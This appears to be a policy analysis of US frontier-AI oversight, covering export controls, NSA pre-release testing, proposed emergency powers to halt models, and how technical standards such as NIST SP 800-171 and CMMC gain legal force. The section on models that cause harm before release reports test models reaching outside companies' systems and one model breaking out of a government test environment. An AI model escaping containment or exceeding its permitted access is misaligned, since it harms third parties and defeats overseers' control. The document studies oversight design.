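### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that denying people American models drives them to Chinese ones. Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after the June directive and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, based on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser call both releases responses to American policy.

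The marketing may have been a response, but a frontier model takes too long to build to have been one. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Low prices could explain much of that growth, and most of it probably came before June. So there is good evidence of a shift towards Chinese models, but little evidence that the directive caused it.

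Gomes argues more generally that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users move to unofficial channels or to foreign providers that nobody in the country can inspect. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. This shows that people evade inconvenient rules at work, but an employee who pastes a report into a chatbot is very different from an attacker who switches models.

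Gomes also points out that outsiders can remove a closed model's safeguards if its host lets them fine-tune it, though the host can inspect the training examples first. The displacement argument is stronger for defenders, who want a reliable supplier and have little reason to hide, than for attackers, many of whom already use open models because they are cheap and run without supervision.

Chinese models do not remove the dependence either. A hospital that adopts Qwen can keep its current copy indefinitely, but Alibaba has not published the full weights of its newest flagship, and the Chinese government may soon have more say over what the company may transfer abroad. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give away the weights to sell the services around them, so users become dependent in another way. Even Woodward and Rogoyski, who recommend open models as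 a hedge, consider them more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

The argument for delay is that, although equivalent models will come, defenders can use a three-month lead to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. Three months can be very useful to an organisation as well staffed as Mozilla. Volunteer maintainers would gain much less, because at their recent pace they would clear only around 290 of Anthropic's thousands of outstanding reports in that time.

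Delay also helps only if defenders can use the models in the meantime, or at least learn what the models have found. Z.AI warned organisations about what GLM-5.3 had found before publishing it. The June directive gave defenders neither access nor findings, and for its first two weeks no customer could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including the American companies it was supposed to protect.

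## Government testing before release and the power to block

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 only after Anthropic had put it on sale, so people who relied on the model lost access. If officials test a model before release, they can find dangers while few people depend on it and nobody outside the company has the weights. But a test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result or the government can force it to.

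### Testing, licensing and emergency powers

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model that can break into poorly defended hospital networks. President Trump's order of June 2 provides for voluntary testing, in which the developer chooses whether to let the government examine the model and then whether to release it. Under mandatory testing, the developer must submit the model but may still be free to release it after a bad result. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, proposes a scheme like this.

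Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it. Under an emergency power, the developer can release the model unless officials find a grave danger, and officials can also order its withdrawal later. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an emergency power of this kind.

| | Who decides on release | Evidence | Timing | Appeal |
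| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary testing (June 2 order) | The developer | Classified test of cyber ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None in the order |
| Mandatory testing (OpenAI's blueprint) | The developer | Government evaluation of abilities and safeguards | Before public release, by a legal deadline | None specified |
| Licensing | The government | Usually what the applicant submits, plus any official tests | Before release | Usually against a refusal |
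| Emergency power (FRONTIER Act) | The developer, unless the commerce secretary steps in | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | At any time | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then a court |

The choice matters most when the testers run out of time. An understaffed licensing office keeps harmless models off the market, whereas under the other arrangements an overworked agency lets dangerous ones through. OpenAI accepts that risk in its blueprint, which would let a developer release a model without penalty if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US testing institute, missed its deadline. This protects companies from agency delays, but Congress could disable the scheme by underfunding CAISI.

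Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed stricter mandatory testing in September 2025, in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment or pay steep daily fines. They would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Testers can learn much more from the weights than from only sending requests to a model, but the department would then hold copies of the country's most valuable models, giving thieves another place to steal them from.

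### The June 2 order

The order puts an intelligence agency, the NSA, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The White House told the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set the level at which a model qualifies. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cyber-defence agency CISA, among others. The process measures only cyber ability, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model.

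The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It would let a developer ask whether a model in development meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

The government's access would last up to 30 days and come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Since 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer only three days. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, although news reports often describe the government's access as coming 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give its model to a group of banks and power companies on September 1, the government might receive it on August 2, and the public could get it on September 2 or in December.

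A month is enough to run an existing test, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically got through AISI's Zero Energy network in less than a day. But AISI took five months to build that network, so if officials discovered that their tests were too easy for a new model, they could not build a comparable network in time.

Section 3(c) of the order bars reading the framework as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so the government cannot use the order to stop a release. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA's finding therefore has no appeal under the order. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

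The government can still use other laws, because the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The promise of no licensing applied to only one government programme.

That episode gave developers a reason to cooperate, but they have others. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden point out that the order doesn't penalize companies for staying out. But companies that stay out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming trusted partners for other companies' models. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, expects that if most of the industry joins, taking part could become the standard of care by which people judge the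 remaining companies.

Foreign developers have more reason to avoid testing. Ropes & Gray warns that giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in the developer's own country. The NSA carries out cyberattacks, so it probably understands them better than any civilian agency does, but a French or Chinese company would hesitate to send it a model for the same reason.

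### Reviews so far and the unpublished framework

Government testing by agreement predates the order. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI considers these pre-release evaluations one of the foundations for a federal law. The order does not mention CAISI, although it requires consultation with the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. So it is unclear how CAISI's civilian tests and the NSA's classified ones are supposed to be coordinated, or what happens if they produce different results for the same model.

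*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9. On July 21, Google said it had also given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. These reviews show that leading developers will cooperate, but both took place before the new framework was due, so they are not evidence of how well it works.

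On August 4, three days after the deadline, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review the current draft. Forlini reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would know the details. It was unclear whether the draft was final.

### Secrecy about the test and about the rules

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing it would show attackers which abilities worry officials most, and the tasks might include attack methods the government does not want to spread. Developers could also train a model on the published questions, which would make its score meaningless.

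But mistakes in a classified test can stay hidden, even from the developer. AISI disclosed the router fault in Zero Energy, so readers can give the result less weight. If a classified network had the same fault, the NSA might designate a model as covered partly because of it, and the developer might never find out.

Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the criteria, and that the criteria do not go through the public comment period usual for federal standards. Levi and colleagues advise companies to get security clearances for staff who will deal with the tests. Cleared employees could challenge a finding if officials let them see it. This would help a company the size of Google much more than a start-up, and would hardly help independent researchers.

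The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework than for the benchmark. Attackers learn little from knowing how a developer requests a review, who may handle the weights, how officials choose trusted partners or how they resolve a disagreement. The order calls for a classified benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret, and the government could publish the framework without revealing the benchmark's contents.

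Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Rules that are both secret and voluntary are worse than rules that are only one or the other, because companies can more easily break a promise the public hasn't seen, and officials can more easily favour one company when its rivals can't compare their treatment with a published rule. The White House could remove most of this problem by publishing the framework and letting cleared reviewers from outside the NSA check the benchmark.

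### What developers would have to do before release

Congress had passed no federal AI law by late October 2026, but several proposals were circulating. OpenAI's blueprint would require more government testing than the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's proposal, but less than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the necessary staff and expertise. CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and could recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, but CAISI could not block the release.

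The FRONTIER Act does not provide for government testing before release. A developer would have to publish a report on the model's risks, including the results of its own assessments, no later than the day it releases the model. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessments by an outside organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The models themselves would not need a licence. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a registration because a model is dangerous.

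A developer could publish its report on the day of release, so the Commerce Department might learn about a new model's abilities no earlier than customers do. Officials could still order the developer to switch off a hosted model, but an order would come too late for an open-weight model because other people would already have copies. Since publishing weights can change the risk, the bill lists it as an example of a change that can require a new report, but the developer could publish that report at the same time as the weights.

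In June Anthropic published *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which recommends that developers test their models for four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations, and publish the results when they release a much more capable model. An independent evaluator would regularly review the company's overall assessment of its risks. In October Politico obtained a draft bill, based on this framework, that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft requires testing, disclosure and periodic outside evaluation. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

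| | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's October draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty around release | Publish a risk report by the day of release | Submit the model to CAISI | Test the model and disclose the findings |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | CAISI cannot | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| What the government must show | Imminent catastrophic risk | No blocking power proposed | Imminent catastrophic risk, under a stricter standard of proof |
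| First chance for a court to consider the order | Usually after up to 45 days | Does not arise | Before the model stops |

All three would override some state laws on the same subjects. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

### What it would take to stop a model

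The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight and help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available.

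The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger were too urgent. The order would then run as follows:

1. On day 0 the secretary serves the order, and it takes effect at once.
2. By day 10 the developer must ask for a hearing if it wants one.
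3. By day 40 at the latest, the secretary decides the case. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the hearing officer can be someone the secretary chose.
4. By day 45 the provisional order lapses, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a full written finding.

A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before an order becomes final, courts could hear only constitutional claims. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and would have to tell Congress about any order within three days.

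The June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under this timetable, they could have ended before the secretary had to decide on a hearing, and well before a court could have examined the evidence. But the secretary would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was, the preliminary basis for the order and what would end it, which is more than a private export letter guarantees.

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide whether to halt a model. The Commerce Department would make the request to the district court in Washington, using the same figures of 50 people or $1 billion. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request, according to a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* on the blog thezvi. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72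 hours to report it to Commerce.

Critics objected mainly to how much the government would have to prove. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate whose analysis appears in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, reads the draft as requiring Commerce to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The court would not defer to the department's judgment. The court would also have to weigh the harm to the developer, but the draft does not explicitly require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thinks this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

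Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also gave the best argument for the weaker power, that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse a stronger one. Anthropic has grounds for this fear, since the Defense Department had designated it a supply-chain risk months before the June directive. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being hard to shut down.

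*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will now rewrite part of the draft. Cimino promised clearer wording on state powers and accepted that the standard "can't be so high that the power never gets used", but did not commit to lowering it.

Court approval can be quick. Cimino compares the proposal to workplace-safety law, under which, Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. Mowshowitz still wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents may be impossible to undo. Under one option listed in Anthropic's June framework, officials could act at once in an emergency, but their order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would meet much of his concern, and with a period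 of about a week, it is probably better than either bill. The government could stop a model the same day, and a company targeted by an official with a grudge would not have to wait 45 days for a judge.

The standard of proof should also depend on how the developer supplies the model. If officials wrongly suspend a hosted model, the developer can switch it back on, although its customers will have lost time and perhaps some protection. Officials cannot reverse the mistake of letting a developer publish a dangerous model's weights. None of the proposals sets a lower standard of proof for blocking the publication of weights.

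The definition of catastrophe causes a more basic problem for cyber-capable models. The strongest evidence so far is that AI makes ordinary intrusions faster, cheaper and more numerous. A model that helped criminals break into 10,000 small companies, costing each one $200,000, would contribute to $2 billion in damage, but no single incident would come near the limit. An emergency power limited in this way could stop a model that was about to black out a region, but it would not cover the harm best supported by evidence. Commerce would also have had difficulty using it against Fable 5 because of a jailbreak.

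Each bill would also make its own procedure the only way to stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act excludes other measures only if they rest substantially on that ground, so officials could still issue an order like the June directive by citing the spread of technology to foreign rivals. Cimino says that Anthropic's draft does not replace export controls, although the reported text bars every other department and official from suspending a model. If Congress wants developers to know which rules apply, it would need to say expressly whether officials can still use other powers to stop a model.

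### Models that cause harm before release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of outside companies. A rule that applies only at release cannot prevent this, because the harm can occur before the developer decides whether to release the model. Some models may never be released, yet a developer can run thousands of copies of them internally to write code or do research.

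The June 2 order covers such models only if developers volunteer them. A company may ask the NSA about a model "under development", but the access period is counted back from the date the company plans to give the model to partners. If the company has no such plan, there would be no date to count from.

OpenAI published its blueprint on the same day as the order, before the disclosures. The blueprint's mandatory CAISI evaluation would take place before public release, so it would miss a model that stays inside the company. Separate periodic assessments would cover "highly capable internal deployments" and how developers monitor them. But the duty to report safety incidents would apply to "deployed models", which might not include a model still in testing.

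The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors drafted in July, covers internal use much better. Large developers would normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Outside assessments would also cover internal use, and an emergency order could suspend it. Developers would have 72 hours to report a "loss of control" of a model, even if no one was hurt. The bill does not define the phrase, so a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it could switch off once it noticed the intrusion.

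Anthropic's position changed after the incidents. Its June framework required a loss of control to be reported only if it caused death or bodily injury, which a break-in at another company's servers would rarely do. According to Cimino, the October draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and lets a court halt internal use. Mowshowitz complains that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would trigger nothing under the draft's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It seems that such an incident would not trigger the power to block but would still have to be reported.

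The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in response to the intrusions, focuses on models in operation rather than on their release. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says companies operating AI models would need the ability to shut them down and cut off risky accounts or activity, and would have to report to the Department of Homeland Security when they used it. The department could also order a shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Shutting down a model limits the damage only after someone notices a problem, and the model can do a lot of harm in the hours before that.

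Tests would still be dangerous in a government laboratory, since Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI. Testers often need to switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, so more testing means capable models run without them more often. Mandatory testing therefore needs rules for isolating the model that apply to both government testers and companies.

The FRONTIER Act lists nine subjects that a developer's safety framework must address, including the security of model weights and the decision to use a model internally. The list does not include isolating test environments, but the Commerce Department could add it when writing the minimum requirements for these frameworks. Developers would also have to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices. For most developers, what they must do in practice to comply would then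 depend on who writes those standards down.

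## How a technical standard becomes a legal requirement

Governments and companies have several ways to give a voluntary technical standard legal force, and have applied them to toymakers, shops and defence contractors for decades.

### Who writes standards

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, which send experts to its committees. A working group writes a draft, and the committee revises it until it reaches consensus, meaning that no important group still firmly objects. The national bodies then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years. ISO doesn't pay the experts, so their employers usually do, which favours companies large enough to spare them.

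*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. If a standard says that a company shall record every login and should review the records weekly, a company that records every login but never reviews the records still conforms.

Industry associations and non-profits also write standards, according to Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. Government agencies do as well. NIST's staff write its security publications, ask the public to comment on drafts, and publish the final versions for free.

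### Citing a standard in a regulation

A US agency can make a standard binding by citing it in a regulation without reprinting it, which is called incorporation by reference. The cited text legally counts as published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, if the people affected can reasonably obtain it and the journal's director approves. The approval covers one dated edition.

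A 1995 law and a White House budget office policy, OMB Circular A-119, direct agencies to use existing voluntary consensus standards rather than write their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. Such standards must come from an open process with a balance of interests, fair procedures and a right of appeal.

For example, ASTM International, a private standards body, wrote a toy safety standard called F963, which was voluntary until Congress made it mandatory in 2008. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule now cites the standard, and toys sold in the United States must meet the parts that apply to them.

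EU product law usually leaves the standard voluntary but rewards companies for following it. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard supporting a particular law. An annex matches each clause to the legal requirement it covers, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. After the national standards bodies vote, the Commission can cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai stress that this presumption comes from the citation, not from the standard itself.

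Under the EU's 2009 toy directive, a toymaker that applies cited standards covering all the relevant safety requirements can check its own design and declare that the toy complies. A toymaker that uses another method has to send a sample to an approved outside laboratory. Both toys may be equally safe, but the second costs more to sell, so most companies follow the standards. A toy that meets the standards is presumed to comply with the law, but that presumption can be rebutted, and authorities can still withdraw a dangerous toy that meets every clause.

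### Contracts, lawsuits and promises

Companies also impose standards on one another. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies created a security standard for card payments, PCI DSS, and banks write it into their contracts with shops. Hackers stole card data from the American shoe retailer Genesco in 2010. Visa alleged breaches of the standard and charged Genesco's banks about $13 million. The banks collected the money from Genesco, which sued Visa to get it back.

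Insurers can also make a security standard binding in effect by asking applicants whether they meet it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The customer agreed to the cancellation and lost its cover, although it had not broken any security law.

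In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side can point to a standard as evidence. A 2018 Ohio law goes further by giving a company sued over a data breach a defence against some claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST SP 800-171. Elsewhere, following common practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 appeal, two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

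A company can also bind itself by advertising that it follows a standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims even when no law requires the company to do what it claims. Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold software to dentists and advertised that its encryption met industry standards. According to the FTC, the product used a weaker method than the one NIST recommends. The company paid $250,000 in 2016 to settle the case.

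Governments can also use procurement to impose a standard on thousands of companies without passing a new law. The US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) has done this with NIST SP 800-171.

### The defence contract clause

NIST SP 800-171 lists security requirements for companies that hold "controlled unclassified information" for the government, such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret. The edition that applies to defence contractors has 110 requirements.

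In August 2015 the Defense Department added a clause to its contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requiring suppliers that held such information to implement the standard immediately. Suppliers protested that they needed more time, and that December the department extended the deadline to December 31, 2017, in a second rule (Federal Register, 2015). The clause also requires suppliers to pass the duty down to many of their subcontractors.

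At first the department mostly accepted suppliers' claims that they met the requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that companies did not consistently implement them, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency. The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for checking companies' compliance. It simplified the scheme after complaints about cost and complexity, and issued the current rule in October 2024.

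CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, for the least sensitive contract information, companies assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and uses all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Some Level 2 companies may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information were to need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government staff assess the companies.

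The contract clause makes the standard binding, and CMMC only tests whether companies comply with it. A company that has never had a CMMC assessment can still breach its contract by failing to meet the standard.

### How the score works

A company's Level 2 score starts at 110 and falls for each requirement it doesn't meet. According to eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the official text of the scoring rule, the company loses five points if not meeting a requirement could lead to significant exploitation of its network or theft of the information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. For two requirements, on multi-factor authentication and encryption, the deduction is three or five points, depending on how much the company has done.

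The score can be negative. By the rule's own lists, 42 requirements are worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. With the two variable requirements at five each, the possible deductions come to

42 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 313

so the lowest score is 110 − 313 = −203. The remaining requirement is to have an up-to-date security plan, which has no point value because an assessor cannot complete an assessment without one.

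Suppose the company behind PrintDesk, the hospital printing program, wins a contract with a military hospital and receives controlled drawings of its network. The company does not scan its systems for vulnerabilities or correct flaws in good time, and each of these costs five points. It also fails to lock idle screens, limit failed login attempts, synchronise its clocks and display privacy notices, which cost one point each. Its score is

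110 − (2 × 5) − (4 × 1) = 96

A company with unmet requirements can get conditional status, which makes it eligible for contracts while it meets the rest. It must score at least 88 out of 110 (80%). PrintDesk's company has 96 but still fails, because eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) does not allow a company to postpone a requirement worth more than one point. The only exception is for encryption that the company uses but the government has not validated. There are also six requirements that a company can never postpone, whatever their point value.

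| What the company has not done | Score | Conditional status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two 5-point and four 1-point requirements | 96 | No, because the 5-point ones cannot wait |
| 22 one-point requirements, none of them barred | 88 | Yes |
| 23 one-point requirements | 87 | No, the score is too low |
| Escorting visitors, and nothing else | 109 | No, this is one of the six |
| Using validated encryption (it uses another kind) | 107 | Yes |

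A company with 88 points can therefore pass while one with 109 fails. If only the total counted, a company could make up for not fixing flaws at all by doing dozens of small things well. If PrintDesk's company starts scanning for and correcting flaws, its score rises to 106 and it can pass conditionally with the other four items unfinished. It then has 180 days to finish them and pass a second check, or its conditional status expires. A senior official must also affirm after every assessment, and every year, that the company complies.

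### What enforcement found

Before CMMC took effect, suppliers were already calculating scores by much the same method and reporting them to the department. In March 2025 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had not met its cybersecurity obligations. It had reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but in July 2022 a consultant told it the true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

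The company reported a score that meant it had lost only six points, but the consultant calculated that it had lost 252 of a possible 313. That gap is too large to come from an honest disagreement about a few requirements.

The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The whistleblower in this case received $851,000. In September 2025 Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 to settle a similar case without admitting liability. The government had alleged that the research arm's score of 98 described a "fictitious" computer environment instead of the systems that held defence information.

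These cases do not show how common false scores are, because prosecutors pursue the worst ones they hear about. But the inspector general's review found inconsistent implementation, so the department had good reason not to rely on companies' own scores.

### The suspension of outside assessments

The department planned to introduce CMMC in phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 was to begin a year later and make outside certification a condition of many contracts.

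The Defense Department estimated that 35% of its suppliers would need an outside Level 2 assessment and only 2% could do their own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). With about 200,000 suppliers, roughly 70,000 companies would need an outside assessment, or more than 23,000 a year on a three-year cycle. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors.

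On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 and announced a 60-day review. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that small suppliers had complained of long waits for assessors and costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that some were reconsidering defence work. Phase 2 was still on hold on November 18, when the head of a five-person company said at a congressional hearing that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix whatever was needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

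The department has told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from both new and existing contracts. The contract clause, all 110 requirements and the self-assessments remain, and the government will assess some companies itself. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, warns that self-reported scores could become key evidence in False Claims Act investigations.

The suspension saves small companies a lot of money, but it makes the department depend again on the kind of score that MORSECORP got wrong. The threat of a lawsuit deters companies only if someone discovers the wrong score, which usually happens after the information has been at risk for years. Reducing the number of companies that need an assessment may be a better way to save money. Witnesses at the November hearing said officials often mark information as controlled when it doesn't need protection, so suppliers have to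 secure far more than necessary. One witness said the department's own task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

Outside assessment continues because large contractors can require it in their own contracts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey in which only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, while 39.5% were undecided. The survey came from Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments and has a financial interest in their continuing. Still, a small supplier could need a certificate because its main customer requires one, even though the government no longer does.

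A standard imposed through procurement is easy to strengthen or weaken. The regulation says only that the department "intends" to require outside certification in the later phases, which helps explain why a memo was enough to stop that requirement. US screening of DNA orders had the same weakness because it depended on a condition of federal research funding.

### Editions that go out of date

The CMMC rule cites Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, from February 2020, but NIST had replaced that version with Revision 3 in May 2024, five months before the Department of Defense published the rule. Revision 3 reorganises the standard into 97 requirements, so adopting it would also mean changing the maximum score of 110.

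Drafters can avoid this by citing whichever edition is current. The defence contract clause did this by requiring the version in effect when the department asked for bids. But when Revision 3 was about to appear, the department told its contracting officers to keep using Revision 2. Otherwise, new contracts would have required an edition that suppliers and assessors had not prepared for. Citing the current edition also lets a standards body change the law without the government's agreement.

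The US toy law makes a sensible compromise by letting revised standards take effect without a new government rule while giving officials a veto. When ASTM revises its standard, the new edition becomes mandatory 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission objects within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. Six months would still be slow for cyber defence, because Mythos Preview turned a patch into an exploit in less than an hour.

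### Paying to read the law

Anyone can download NIST SP 800-171 for free, but many standards bodies fund their work by selling copies of their standards. When a law incorporates one of these standards, a small toymaker may have to pay to find out what the law requires, and parents may have to pay to check whether it protects their children.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards, which are written for EU laws at the European Commission's request, are part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org of California and Right to Know of Ireland, had asked the Commission for four of these standards, three of them about toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that people may need to read the standards to check whether a product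 complies, and it found an overriding public interest in releasing them. It did not abolish copyright in standards.

American courts have also allowed people to post standards that have become law. In *Veeck*, a 2002 case, a federal appeals court ruled that a website owner could post the building codes of two Texas towns, although the towns had adopted them from a private organisation's copyrighted model. In 2023 another appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that regulations had incorporated by reference, because copying them for free public use was fair use. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

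Standards bodies reply that if everyone can read their work free, nobody will pay for the next edition. The 2023 court rejected this argument because the publishers could show little lost revenue after years of free posting. The concern is more serious for a body that sells only a few specialised standards. Free read-only access is a possible compromise. For example, the CMMC rule incorporates three ISO standards for assessors and accreditation bodies, and anyone can view them online this way. This is enough to check a clause, but inconvenient for a company that must build its procedures around the text. A government that makes a standard compulsory could instead pay for the right to publish it.

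### Companies that write their own rules

Companies know their products better than officials do, so a standard written without them may be unworkable. But they also have an interest in requirements that are cheap for them to meet or expensive for their rivals. In 1980 a maker of plastic pipe for electrical wiring asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product in the National Electrical Code, which many US states and cities adopt as law. Steel manufacturers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel company behind the plan was not immune from antitrust law just because governments often adopt the code.

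OMB Circular A-119's requirement for a balance of interests is meant to prevent this, but a balanced membership list does little if consumer groups cannot afford to send anyone to the meetings. A government veto, like the one in the toy law, is a stronger protection if the agency has staff who understand the standard well enough to use the veto.

NIST SP 800-171 doesn't have this problem because a public agency wrote it. But suppliers still influenced how far the government enforced it, first by getting the deadline extended in 2015 and then by complaining about CMMC. Some of those complaints were justified, so such influence isn't always a sign of regulatory capture.

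### Meeting the list and missing the risk

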